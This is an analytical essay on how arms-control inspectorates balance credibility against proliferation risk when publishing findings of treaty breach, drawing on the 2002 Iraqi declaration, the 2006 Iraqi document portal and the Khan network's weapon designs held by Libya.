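# Proliferation-Sensitive Technical Detail in Published Findings of Treaty Breach

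## What a finding must show and how its details can spread know-how

Arms control agreements forbid states to build, hold or use certain weapons, and many have an international body check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemical arms. UNMOVIC, a United Nations commission, did it for Iraq before the 2003 war. A body that gathers and assesses evidence of compliance is called an inspectorate. A compliance finding is an official statement, with reasons, that a party has or has not kept an obligation under an agreement.

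Evidence that a state built something prohibited often includes information about how to build it. Proliferation-sensitive detail is information that would help someone else acquire the prohibited weapon, capability or method, and whoever writes a finding of breach has to decide how much of it to publish. The IAEA faced that choice when it added an annex on suspected weapons work to its 2011 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Inspectors would face the same choice under an agreement on artificial intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattack reaches a set level. An inspectorate that found a breach of such a rule would have to explain how it knew.

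### What has to be shown

Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations and inspections, have a written procedure for findings of breach. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states, and the Board makes the formal finding. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, counted six states that the IAEA had reported this way by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Yet Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that "non-compliance" still has no agreed definition. He takes it to mean a material breach, one that affects the purpose of the agreement.

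On his account, the Board can find a state in breach on any of three grounds. It may conclude that the state diverted nuclear material, meaning that the state used for a weapon material it had promised to use for peaceful purposes. It may conclude only that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, which the negotiators of the model safeguards agreement allowed for because they thought outright proof unlikely. Or it may find that the state refused to cooperate, which is itself a breach.

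These grounds call for very different evidence. To show a refusal, the Board needs dates, letters and a list of places that inspectors could not enter, and none of that teaches anyone to build anything. The June 2025 finding against Iran was, at least on its face, mostly about refusal. In its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board recalled that it had based the finding on Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites.

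Diversion is harder to write about. Carlson thinks inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon in a state under full safeguards. They would more probably find signs of weapons-related work, which are persuasive only if their significance is explained. Explaining why a piece of equipment makes little sense outside a weapons programme means explaining something about weapons. Carlson notes that the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board may not argue that some material must be for a bomb because nobody knows its purpose. It has to consider any reasonable innocent explanation seriously, and ruling one out tends to require technical specifics.

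### Who reads a finding

The accused state needs reasons so that it can answer the charge. The model safeguards agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), requires the Board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, the Agency may not draw a conclusion about a question or inconsistency until the state has had a chance to clear it up. The state has few other places to argue its case, because the model agreement sends most disputes to arbitration on request but exempts the Board's finding that it cannot rule out diversion. In Carlson's reading, the burden of explanation shifts to the state once undeclared material turns up. The state can hardly explain the material without knowing which material, site and year are at issue.

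Giving the accused state all the evidence in private usually carries little proliferation risk, since a guilty state learns little from an account of its own work. The exception is evidence from elsewhere, such as from another customer of the same smuggler, which may contain know-how the accused never had.

Other parties need reasons because they have to decide what to do. Similar facts do not always lead to the same verdict. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt a little later had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. Carlson reports that the Board treated these breaches as very serious but did not find either state non-compliant. A government asked to back sanctions against a third state will want to know why that state's case is worse than those two. Governments do disagree. The IAEA resolution of June 2026 passed with 21 votes in favour, 3 against and 10 abstentions.

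Sharing the reasons for a finding only with governments could still spread know-how, because a state with its own weapons ambitions may well be among them. The IAEA's Statute, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's official gazette, obliges the Board to report non-compliance to all members, as well as to the Security Council and the General Assembly of the United Nations.

The public needs reasons to believe the finding, and its belief matters because governments may ask it to accept the hardships of sanctions or war. If the finding gives only a verdict, people have to trust an institution that the accused state will be trying to discredit. However, most citizens could not judge an engineering drawing and depend on independent specialists who can. For the public to believe the finding, it may be enough that someone outside the dispute has seen the evidence.

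Anyone who wants to imitate a breach can also read the published finding. Nobody owes them reasons, but a published document cannot exclude them. The IAEA Board lifted the "official use only" restriction from its June 2026 resolution the same day it adopted the text. That resolution is three pages long and refers to a separate report for the facts, so the harder decision is who may read the longer report.

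### Six things a reader can learn

A harmless example helps separate the kinds of detail. Suppose the bakers in a region have agreed never to make bread that stays soft for a month, and an inspector catches one of them doing it. Another baker might learn any of the following from the inspector's finding.

- That the thing is possible. If she writes only that the bakery sold such bread, rivals who had thought it a fantasy now know better. Existence disclosure means revealing that something can be done, without saying how, and a finding that someone has done it can seldom avoid this.
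- Which route works. She adds that the baker treated the dough and left the wrapping alone. Rivals can drop half of their experiments.
- The recipe. She prints quantities, temperatures and the order of the steps. This is recipe-level detail: information specific enough for a reader to follow as instructions.
- Where to buy the parts. She names the mill that sold the unusual flour.
- Which public claim is correct. Three trade magazines have already printed three different accounts of the method, and she remarks that the second magazine had it right. That is confirmation, an official statement that tells readers which of several public claims or approaches is right. She has published no new method, and yet her readers can now stop trying the other two.
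- How the baker hid the breach. He worked at night and entered the flour in his books as animal feed. This helps nobody to bake, but it helps a baker who already knows how to get past the next inspection.

Removing one of these can leave the others in place. The inspector might use a functional description, which gives the purpose of a component or method but not how it is made or carried out, such as "an additive that slows staling". That protects the recipe but still reveals the route. Or she might use excision, which means removing passages from a document before sharing or publishing it, and strike out the name of the mill. The recipe would still be just as useful to anyone who can find another mill.

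Some kinds of detail also become less useful to an imitator over time. A supplier's name is of little use once the authorities have shut him down, but nobody can withdraw a published recipe. Some kinds have honest uses too, since other mills need to know what sort of order to refuse and other inspectors need to know about the animal feed.

### Bostrom's typology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest general list of such dangers in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards in two ways: by the form in which the information travels and by the effect it has.

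Of the forms Bostrom describes, a data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint, and corresponds closely to recipe-level detail. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer could work out alone. Bostrom includes cases where merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes imitation more likely. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent idea, even one already in the open literature, because this spares an adversary from searching through countless ways of doing harm. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, including a way of organising work. The remaining two forms matter less here. A signaling hazard lies in what others can infer from a message about its sender, and an evocation hazard lies in the vividness of a description.

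An inspectorate fears two of the effects he lists. Information poses an enemy hazard when it strengthens a particular adversary, and a development hazard when it adds to what people in general can do.

The typology fits the six disclosures unevenly. "Idea hazard" covers both the fact that something is possible and the route to it. An inspectorate has to separate these because it can often withhold the route but hardly ever the fact. A supplier's name is data in form, but it provides access rather than an understanding of the weapon, and only while the supplier stays in business. Details of how a breach was hidden come closest to a template hazard, though they harm the inspection system and the method of concealment may have nothing to do with the forbidden technology.

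Confirmation fits the headings least well. The closest is attention hazard, but an imitator who has been weighing three published methods for years has already given them his attention. He needs a reason to trust one of them. An inspectorate's confirmation gives him that reason because the inspectorate has seen the evidence, whereas the same sentence from an anonymous enthusiast would be worth very little to him.

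Bostrom makes two observations that editors of a finding should keep in mind. First, further discussion of an idea can do harm even when the idea is already public, so the fact that a detail is on the internet does not settle whether to publish it. Second, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable, so a blacked-out paragraph may show him where to look. Bostrom expressly leaves aside how serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of publishing. His list can therefore help an inspectorate notice a danger, but not decide whether to accept it.

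### Other reasons to delete

Inspectorates also withhold information that would not help anyone build a weapon. The Additional Protocol's article on managed access, as reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book, lets a state ask for limits on what inspectors see for three separate reasons: to prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The limits must still allow the Agency to provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on. The article governs visits rather than publications, but the same distinction between reasons applies to published findings.

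Publishing a commercial secret may harm its owner, who can consent to the risk, but publishing proliferation-sensitive detail may harm strangers, and no one can consent for them. Commercial secrets are also easier to work around. Under the model agreement, a state can ask for a separate accounting area around a sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out. Baker, writing about AI agreements, is mainly concerned with secrets of this sort. He wants verification that catches violators quickly without exposing so many industrial or state secrets that governments refuse it, and he recommends work on privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips. Such methods could make inspection acceptable, but they would not determine what the inspectorate may publish after it catches a violator.

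Intelligence sources also need protection, even when the details that could expose them have no technical value. A government may be able to tell from the date of a photograph, for example, which of its officials took it. People named in a finding may face reprisals, or may be innocent.

One deletion can serve several of these purposes, which invites abuse. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on them. For example, a government may remove a supplier's name to keep buyers away or to spare a well-connected firm, and a reader who sees only the gap cannot tell which.

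### The conflict

The difficulty can be put as an argument.

1. Credibility requires detail: readers who do not already trust the inspectorate will believe a finding of breach only if they can see specific evidence for it.
2. Detail can enable imitation: specific evidence of a breach can help a reader to repeat it.
3. For some breaches the two overlap: the evidence that would persuade is also the evidence that would help, and nothing harmless persuades as well.
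4. Therefore some findings cannot be both fully reasoned in public and safe.

The argument assumes that at least some of the details that make a finding persuasive could also spread know-how. People tend to leave this assumption unstated, but the argument fails without it, since a finding might persuade with one set of details and be dangerous only because of another. A finding of refused access, for example, can persuade without including any dangerous details.

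The conclusion applies to reasons given in public, but inspectorates can also give reasons to a restricted audience. They can issue a tiered report, which presents the same finding in more detail to some readers than to others. Or they can appoint a cleared reviewer, an outside expert who may read the full evidence and reports publicly on whether it supports the finding. Either method works only if doubters will trust someone else's account of what they cannot read.

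Three examples test whether a finding can show enough evidence to be credible without spreading know-how. The first is the edited version of Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration. The second is the bomb designs sold by the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which inspectors sealed in Libya and the Swiss government destroyed. The third is the information that AI developers leave out of their published safety reports.

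Whether published detail enables imitation is an empirical question. Much depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. If a weapon requires a great deal of it, even a full recipe may not help an imitator much. The Iraqi documents that the United States published in 2006 and the later public listing of the Novichok nerve agents are both relevant cases.

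The detail needed to prove a breach can overlap with the detail that spreads know-how. The IAEA's 2011 annex and the OPCW's reports on Novichok poisonings are test cases, since a less specific text might or might not have persuaded the same readers. For AI, the overlap may depend on how negotiators draft the rule. If the rule caps the computing power used for training, an inspectorate can prove a breach by showing how much the developer used, but if it forbids a particular training method, the inspectorate has to show that the developer used that method.

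## Iraq's weapons records: the edited declaration of 2002 and the publications of 2006

In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which required Iraq to submit a full declaration of its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq handed over nearly 12,000 pages on 7 December. The declaration was Iraq's own account, not a compliance finding, but Council members would use it to judge Iraq's compliance. Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times that the American government wanted to compare the text with its own intelligence to find omissions that would put Iraq in fresh violation. Inspectors were about to cut passages from the declaration, which was awkward because a gap in it could count as evidence of a breach.

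### Who saw the declaration and when

Iraq itself had asked for caution. In a cover letter, its foreign minister, Naji Sabri, warned that publishing the details, especially those on research and production techniques, was risky and went against non-proliferation norms. Iraq was accused of hiding its past and may have had other reasons to limit who read them, but the inspectors agreed with the warning.

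According to UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it* (2002), Council members agreed the day before the handover that UNMOVIC would hold the document, and that UNMOVIC and the IAEA would review it in light of the disarmament and non-proliferation treaties. None of the 15 members would read the text until the inspectors had finished, and the members would then meet again to decide what to do with it.

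That agreement lasted two days. According to Preston, the screening would have taken seven to ten days, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice decided late that Friday that they did not want to wait. Over the weekend Powell telephoned officials in Colombia, which held the Council's rotating presidency. He had just visited the country to announce large increases in American military aid. A Colombian diplomat later acknowledged that his government had taken a "political decision" to go along.

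UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* reported that the presidency announced late on Sunday that it would release the document to members with the expertise to assess the proliferation risks. In practice these were the five permanent members, the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, gave the text to the Americans, who took it to Washington and made copies for the other four.

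American officials argued that the Security Council's five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and would learn nothing from an unedited account of Iraq's attempt to build them. John Negroponte, then the US ambassador to the UN, added that the analysis would go faster with help from states that knew the subject. The ten elected members had all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons, and the treaty restricts what such states may learn about making them.

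This is a reasonable case for the nuclear volumes, but those came to about 2,400 pages, a fifth of the declaration. Having a nuclear arsenal gives a state no special claim to read about chemical or biological weapons, or to see a list of suppliers. Hansard (2002) records that the MP Paul Flynn asked in the House of Commons whether the government would publish the names of British firms listed as suppliers to Iraq's military industries. The British government already had the unedited text, which ten members of the Council did not have.

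Access to the unedited declaration depended more on a state's legal status under the NPT than on what it already knew about nuclear weapons. Five countries were due to join the Security Council in January 2003, and the Colombian ambassador said they too would receive edited copies. One of them was Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

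Several of the excluded members objected. Syria's ambassador said the change went against every kind of logic by which the Council had worked. Norway's foreign minister complained that his country was being treated as a "second-class country", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, did not object at first. When a reporter asked him whether the arrangement was democratic, he replied that the Council was master of its own deliberations, according to the transcript in Scoop's *UNSC decides to release Iraqi declaration to some*. By 11 December, though, he was calling Washington's handling of the document "unfortunate".

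Iraq used the episode to attack the evidence. Rizvi (2002), in *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report*, described an Iraqi warning that Washington could distort the declaration's contents. The warning seems to have had little basis, since the IAEA had received the nuclear volumes separately in Vienna. But the Council had given Iraq the opportunity to make it by letting one interested party take the text away for copying.

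A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, so the five permanent members cannot pass one without at least four elected members. Elected members that had not read the full declaration would therefore have to help decide whether Iraq had kept its obligations.

### What the inspectors cut

According to UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready* (2002), Blix told reporters that his staff were removing only "cookbooks for proliferation". The permanent members had until 13 December to offer their views. A British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC had the final say on cuts to the chemical, biological and missile sections, and the IAEA on cuts to the nuclear section.

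The IAEA gave its criteria in the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, a briefing to the Council on 19 December. It listed three classes of material among the things it had excised:

- information on weapons technology, or on the processes for turning nuclear material into a weapon;
- descriptions of Iraq's own attempts to develop such technology and processes, or sensitive equipment for producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs);
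- anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or as a guide to where to buy it.

The first class is mostly recipe-level detail. The third concerns access to parts. The IAEA evidently thought a bare list of equipment was dangerous even without the sellers' names, presumably because a reader could learn from it what equipment he needs. The second class causes the most trouble for a finding of breach. A description of what Iraq tried to build can reveal a workable route and help an imitator avoid Iraq's failures, but it also describes the violation, so the IAEA was removing evidence of the breach when it cut this material.

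The loss probably mattered less in December 2002 than it would have in 1991. The IAEA had reported in detail on Iraq's past nuclear weapons programme years earlier, so no one was asking the Council to decide whether it had existed. The agency's main open question was whether Iraq was truthful in saying that nothing had materially changed since 1998. Weapon designs from the 1980s could not settle that, but inspections, environmental samples and import records might.

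Even so, the elected members had to take some things on trust. The IAEA told the Council that Iraq had supplied no new documents on the matters that earlier reports had marked for clarification, particularly weapons design and the development of centrifuges for enriching uranium. The agency had cut material on these same subjects from the elected members' copies, so only the permanent members could check the statement against the declaration.

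The IAEA also stated its general rule in two ways that do not quite match. It first said that its editing had been "minimal", consistent with the principle that proliferation-sensitive information should not be released. Under this version, the editors would remove all sensitive information and give the Council the rest. The IAEA then said that it had tried to balance preventing proliferation against informing members as fully as possible. Such a balance would sometimes mean leaving in a slightly sensitive passage because the Council badly needed it, which the first version rules out. The briefing gives no example that would show which version the editors followed.

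Elected members collected their copies late on 17 December. RFE/RL (2002), the American-funded broadcaster, put the edited version at 3,000 pages, while the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported 3,500 pages from UNMOVIC and another 2,000 from the IAEA. RFE/RL's figure may cover only UNMOVIC's share. By Dawn's count, the IAEA passed on about five-sixths of the nuclear dossier, which is consistent with its claim to have cut little.

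UNMOVIC's share looks far more drastic, but censorship can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. Blix had promised only a working version of "the main part" of the text. Some of the thousands of missing pages may have been annexes or Arabic material that the editors had not yet reached, but no published breakdown shows whether they were.

The editing also left the inspectors less time to assess the declaration. The analysts who knew enough to remove dangerous passages were also the ones who could judge whether the declaration was true, and they had spent the week on the editing. In his briefing on 19 December, printed in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19*, Blix said that preparing the working version had kept his analysts "fully occupied", so his comments on the substance had to be provisional. He acknowledged that some members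 had had the text for only one day.

### Whose gaps?

After Blix and the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had briefed the Council, Powell said that the declaration contained a "pattern of systematic…gaps" amounting to another material breach. The Arms Control Association, which reported the remark, noted that such language could be used to justify an invasion. A day earlier, Dawn had quoted a Council diplomat who had just seen the edited version and also found it full of gaps. He said, however, that these seemed to have been made by UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the five permanent members, "not by Iraq".

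Powell and the diplomat were talking about different texts. Powell's government had the full declaration, so he could know that a passage was missing from the original. The diplomat had the edited version and could not tell whether Iraq had left a passage out or the editors had removed it, unless the editors had visibly marked the cut.

In 1999 Iraq gave the UN a table of its additional imports of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, including the bacteria it had used to produce biological weapons. Blix told the Council that Iraq had left the table out of its 2002 declaration and would have to explain why. An editor might also have removed such a table as a guide to procurement, so an elected member who noticed its absence would have needed Blix to tell him that Iraq was responsible. A list giving the place and class of each cut would have answered most such questions without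 revealing what the inspectors had removed.

The diplomat also said he could find neither a summary nor a statement by Iraq that it had no weapons programmes. But the IAEA quoted such a statement about the nuclear programme from an "Extended Summary", and Blix reported that Iraq still denied having any prohibited weapons. The diplomat may have been describing only UNMOVIC's five binders, which did not cover nuclear matters. If the summary was missing from his set, however, he lacked Iraq's central claim, which was very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

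The redaction was also careless. UNMOVIC had blacked out the names of foreign companies and individuals and of some Iraqis, apparently in a rush, and the diplomat could still make out the names of some West German and Swiss firms in the 709-page missile section. When asked earlier whether inspectors would remove suppliers' names, Blix had said that this was "subject to the Security Council agreement", so the decision was at least partly political. Covering names badly is arguably worse than either publishing or withholding them, because the ink draws attention to firms that readers can still identify.

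### Generalising instead of deleting

UNMOVIC had more freedom in writing its own account. In late 2004 its staff began a compendium of what inspectors had learned about Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, leaving the nuclear programme to the IAEA. UNMOVIC did not publish the full text, which ran to five volumes and 1,500 pages. In June 2006 it issued a 69-page public version, *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes*, which it described as written in "deliberately general terms". It left out sensitive information about technology, research and products, and the names of countries, individuals, and foreign companies, institutions and banks.

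An editor can delete words and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, or generalise by replacing the sentence with a vaguer one that is still true. UNMOVIC's chapter on biological weapons contains several good examples of generalising.

Iraq had converted a legitimate civilian plant to make biological agents. UNMOVIC wrote that inspectors had found this kind of conversion so hard to detect because it had lasted only a short time and the site had needed "only minor adjustments". A list of the adjustments would be close to a set of instructions. If UNMOVIC had blacked out such a list, readers would not have known how big a job the conversion was. From the general phrase, a future inspector can learn what they need to know, that the job was small, without learning how to do it.

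The account of Iraq's biological bombs is similar. In October 1991 UN inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that they took to be part of the chemical arsenal. They understood only later that Iraq had made them for biological agents. UNMOVIC explained that the inspectors had not appreciated the significance of certain markings or of an unusual internal coating, but in that passage it did not say what the coating was made of. This is roughly a functional description, since readers learn that there was a physical sign and that trained people missed it.

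Elsewhere in the chapter, UNMOVIC gave exact figures. Iraq declared that it had filled 157 bombs of one type with biological agents and later destroyed them. Inspectors had accounted for 128 by the time they left in March 2003, leaving 29 unaccounted for. UNMOVIC could publish these figures because a count of the bombs helps check whether they were destroyed without revealing how to fill one. Making the whole document as vague as its sensitive passages would have removed its best evidence.

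The chapter also suggests that the evidence that exposes a violation may not be dangerous to publish. Inspectors were trying to reconcile Iraq's imports of growth media with its account of how it had used them, and under their pressure Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents in bulk. The decisive evidence was at least partly this accounting discrepancy, which UNMOVIC could publish without describing how Iraq had produced the agents.

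One drawback of generalising is that a general sentence leaves no trace of the detail it replaced, whereas a black bar shows that something is missing and roughly how much. Readers of the summary know that UNMOVIC wrote in general terms overall, but they cannot tell whether a particular sentence is vague because UNMOVIC withheld the detail or because it didn't know it. UNMOVIC often didn't know, since Iraq had destroyed many of its records and gave many of its figures from memory.

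A much longer public version, UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), followed a year later. In the foreword, Demetrius Perricos, then UNMOVIC's acting head, wrote that his staff had "removed or generalized" many technical details. The unpublished full text, the short summary and the Compendium together formed a kind of tiered report. Most of the Compendium's references are to documents the public cannot see, so outsiders could check little more of the evidence than before.

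Perricos tried to earn trust in other ways. His staff put the inspectors' own judgments in separate boxes, so that readers could tell them from Iraq's declarations, and in places explained the inspectors' reasoning. The chapter on lessons discusses mistakes openly. The shorter summary had already disclosed that inspectors visited a vaccine plant for four years and judged it legitimate, until Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents there. Readers have some reason to believe an institution's reported successes when it also reports its failures, and reporting such failures reveals no weapons know-how.

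### The Operation Iraqi Freedom Document Portal

US and allied forces captured more than two million Iraqi documents during the 2003 invasion. On 16 March 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the first nine on a public website, the Operation Iraqi Freedom Document Portal. The director, John Negroponte, had been US ambassador to the UN in December 2002, when he defended giving the unedited declaration only to the permanent members of the Security Council.

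Negroponte was responding to pressure from Congress. Pincus (2006), in *U.S. Releases First Of Seized Iraqi Papers*, quotes Peter Hoekstra, chairman of the House intelligence committee, who wanted to "unleash the power of the Internet" on the files. Hoekstra hoped volunteers would find out whether Saddam Hussein had destroyed, hidden or moved his weapons before the war. The government released the papers in Arabic, without translations, and attached an unusual warning that it had not determined that they were authentic or accurate.

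The first complaint came within weeks, in April, when Perricos told American officials that one of the files contained information about Iraq's chemical weapons programme. Kerr reports in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that UNMOVIC's spokesman said the file held "recipes" and "cookbooks" which UNMOVIC thought should not be public. UNMOVIC was well placed to notice because Iraq had given it the same document years before. The Americans took the file down about a week later but kept adding to the portal.

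The documents on Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War appeared in September, according to NPR's *U.S. Site Suspended for Posting Nuclear Documents* (2006). Experts worried about the material on triggering a bomb and on ways past particular engineering problems. In October, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, protested to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the weapons laboratories.

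Reuters' *US scientists protested Web site nuclear data* (2006), relaying the New York Times, reports that managers at the Administration passed the warning to their counterparts in Negroponte's office, and that the government withdrew two nuclear papers. But a senior official said the objections "stayed at the mid-levels" and never reached senior management. The portal closed on Thursday 2 November, after the Times asked about the nuclear material and the complaints. By then it held roughly a dozen documents that nuclear weapons experts described as a basic guide to building an atom bomb.

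Negroponte's office was responsible for clearing the documents, and an Army research office ran the site. It is less clear what the clearance involved. Officials had already reviewed the papers, but Pincus reports that they had been looking for useful intelligence. A document with no intelligence value in 2006 could still be very useful to someone trying to build a bomb. Pincus, Kerr and Reuters don't mention weapons designers among the people who approved files for posting, but they don't rule out that some were involved.

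Accounts also conflict on whether the IAEA had warned the United States. Cornwell (2006) reported in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* that the agency was "shocked" and was said to have protested privately to the United States in the last week of October. NPR listed the IAEA among the groups that protested, but dated the objections to September. An IAEA official, however, told Kerr on 22 November that inspectors had expressed concern only internally, and that the agency had not yet warned the United States when the Times article appeared.

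In a third report, *U.S. Shuts Web Site that Contained Nuclear Details*, Linzer (2006) wrote that Negroponte's office attributed the closure to complaints from "UN weapons inspectors", which could mean the IAEA, UNMOVIC (which had complained in April), or both. The denial seems somewhat more reliable because Kerr's source spoke for the IAEA, while Cornwell was repeating what others had told the press. It is also possible that an IAEA inspector spoke informally to an American diplomat and that his superiors did not count this as a warning.

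### The case against closing the site

Some doubted that the documents were dangerous. In Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, Steven Aftergood, who edited the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter on government secrecy, agreed that governments should protect proliferation-sensitive data. He noted that his own organisation does not publish detailed blueprints of working weapons, even when they are publicly available. But he argued that the basics of bomb construction had been public for decades, that experts had repeatedly announced that some new publication had given away the secret, and that calling such documents "cookbooks" grossly exaggerated their usefulness. An intelligence official quoted by Cornwell made a similar point, comparing the papers to a road map that helps only someone who has a car.

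Aftergood was more worried about what officials would do next. In January 2002 the same Times reporter, William Broad, had written that the government was selling declassified documents on the production of biological weapons. Officials then withdrew many thousands of documents, which Aftergood thought was probably prudent. But he blamed the 2002 story for a continuing expansion of controls on unclassified information, including a White House memorandum that March. He expected the new story to expand those controls further and make officials less willing to try releasing anything.

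The way the portal closed gives his worry some support. Experts had objected to about a dozen nuclear papers and, earlier, to one chemical file, but the government shut down the whole site, including material with no technical content, such as Iraqi intelligence reports from 2001 and 2002 on rumours about Islamic militants. If the October warning had reached someone with the authority to withdraw the remaining nuclear papers, the rest of the site might have stayed up. Officials did say they expected to reopen it with more care.

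Aftergood's argument is weaker when applied to the documents themselves. The basics were public, but that does not show that these papers contained only basics. Specialists who had seen them said they went well beyond what was easily available online. Aftergood could reply that specialists have an interest in guarding their subject. NPR reported in November that the danger was still in dispute.

### Why the two releases came out so differently

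UNMOVIC's editors had spent years on the programmes they were describing, so they knew which details had given Iraq trouble and would therefore help someone else. The American government had people whose knowledge of nuclear weapons was comparable, and probably better. But those at Livermore could complain about a document only after it was public, and their complaint had to pass through two agencies. The portal therefore failed mainly because of its procedure. Nobody at Livermore could hold back its documents for review, as the inspectors had held back the declaration from the elected members in 2002 until they had finished with it.

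Perricos and Hoekstra also had different purposes. Perricos wanted to leave a record that would teach future inspectors specific lessons, so his staff could judge whether each detail was needed. Hoekstra wanted the public to find things that officials had overlooked, so nobody could say in advance which pages were dispensable. That does not excuse posting the nuclear papers, because they predated 1991 and could hardly show what had become of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Withholding them would have barely hindered Hoekstra's search. Kerr noted in late 2006 that no official evidence had emerged from the files to contradict the finding that Iraq had no illicit weapons.

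UNMOVIC wrote a summary, while the Americans posted original documents. Originals are attractive as evidence because readers seem to need no intermediary. But a captured paper rewritten in vaguer words is no longer an original, so officials can only publish it, strike parts out or withhold it. The inspectors faced the same constraint with Iraq's declaration in 2002, which is partly why their version had so many gaps. Originals also contain much that a summary would omit, such as drawings, failed attempts and the solutions to them, and this material is often the most useful to an imitator.

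The portal gained little credibility from publishing original documents, because the government declined to vouch for them. Its disclaimer had the accidental benefit of denying imitators official confirmation that the nuclear papers were sound. The experts' protests and the portal's closure then came close to providing that confirmation. Anyone who had saved copies in September or October now had good reason to think the nuclear files were worth studying.

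## Nuclear weapon designs from the Khan network: sealed in Libya, destroyed in Switzerland

UNMOVIC and the IAEA could cut the dangerous pages from Iraq's declaration and still pass on much of the rest, but cutting the dangerous parts of a weapon design leaves almost nothing. Libya and Switzerland both held such designs in the 2000s, and both sets came from the Khan network.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's atom bomb, ran a clandestine network that sold nuclear technology to other states. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) traces his dealings with Libya back to January 1984, when he offered to sell it centrifuges for enriching uranium. Libya declined because it thought the project too demanding, but it later became a customer, and the network arranged for suppliers in 13 countries to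 make and ship the equipment. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon.

### Libya's documents

In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes and handed the documents to the IAEA. The documents went to the United States under IAEA seal at the end of January 2004. As a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, the United States could hold them without breaking the treaty. A seal lets the IAEA see whether someone has opened a package, but it doesn't stop the holder from opening it. The documents were still under seal outside Libya in September 2008.

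The IAEA told its member states very little about the designs. On 20 February 2004, it reported that Libya had acquired documents on weapon design and fabrication, which Libya said it had received from a foreign source. The IAEA's report on Iran four days later, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), noted that the two countries had bought similar enrichment and conversion technology from largely the same foreign sources, but did not mention Libya's weapon documents.

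In May the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) stated roughly when Libya had received the documents. It also relayed Libya's claims that it had received no others, that none were in electronic form and that it had never acted on the documents. Governments did not learn what type of weapon the documents described, what it was made of or whether it would work. The IAEA disclosed much more about Libya's centrifuges in the same report, including the numbers of machines, the material of some parts and the general contents of two compact disks.

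This was enough for the Board of Governors, which found Libya non-compliant on 10 March 2004. The finding rested on Libya's failures to meet its safeguards agreement, mainly its failure to report nuclear material and what it had done with it. The Board mentioned the weapon documents only in the preamble to its resolution, which the UN Security Council (2004) circulated. ElBaradei called the acquisition "a matter of utmost concern" in his *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors (Excerpts)*, but no government had to judge the design in order to vote, because Libya had confessed and the reporting failures were a breach on their own.

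The contents did matter to one question, whether Libya had really left the documents untouched. The IAEA was surprised that a state putting so much effort into enrichment had not even checked whether the design was credible. Libya's account would be easier to believe if the documents were obviously incomplete or poor. But an official opinion on their quality would also have confirmed it for anyone with a copy.

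The IAEA looked for evidence elsewhere, visiting more than two dozen institutes, factories and military sites that might have been able to support weapons work. Its May 2004 report lists them. Inspectors found no place with a dedicated capability to make weapon components. By 2008 the IAEA had concluded that Libya's account was "not inconsistent" with its own findings. The agency uses that phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but nothing credible against it.

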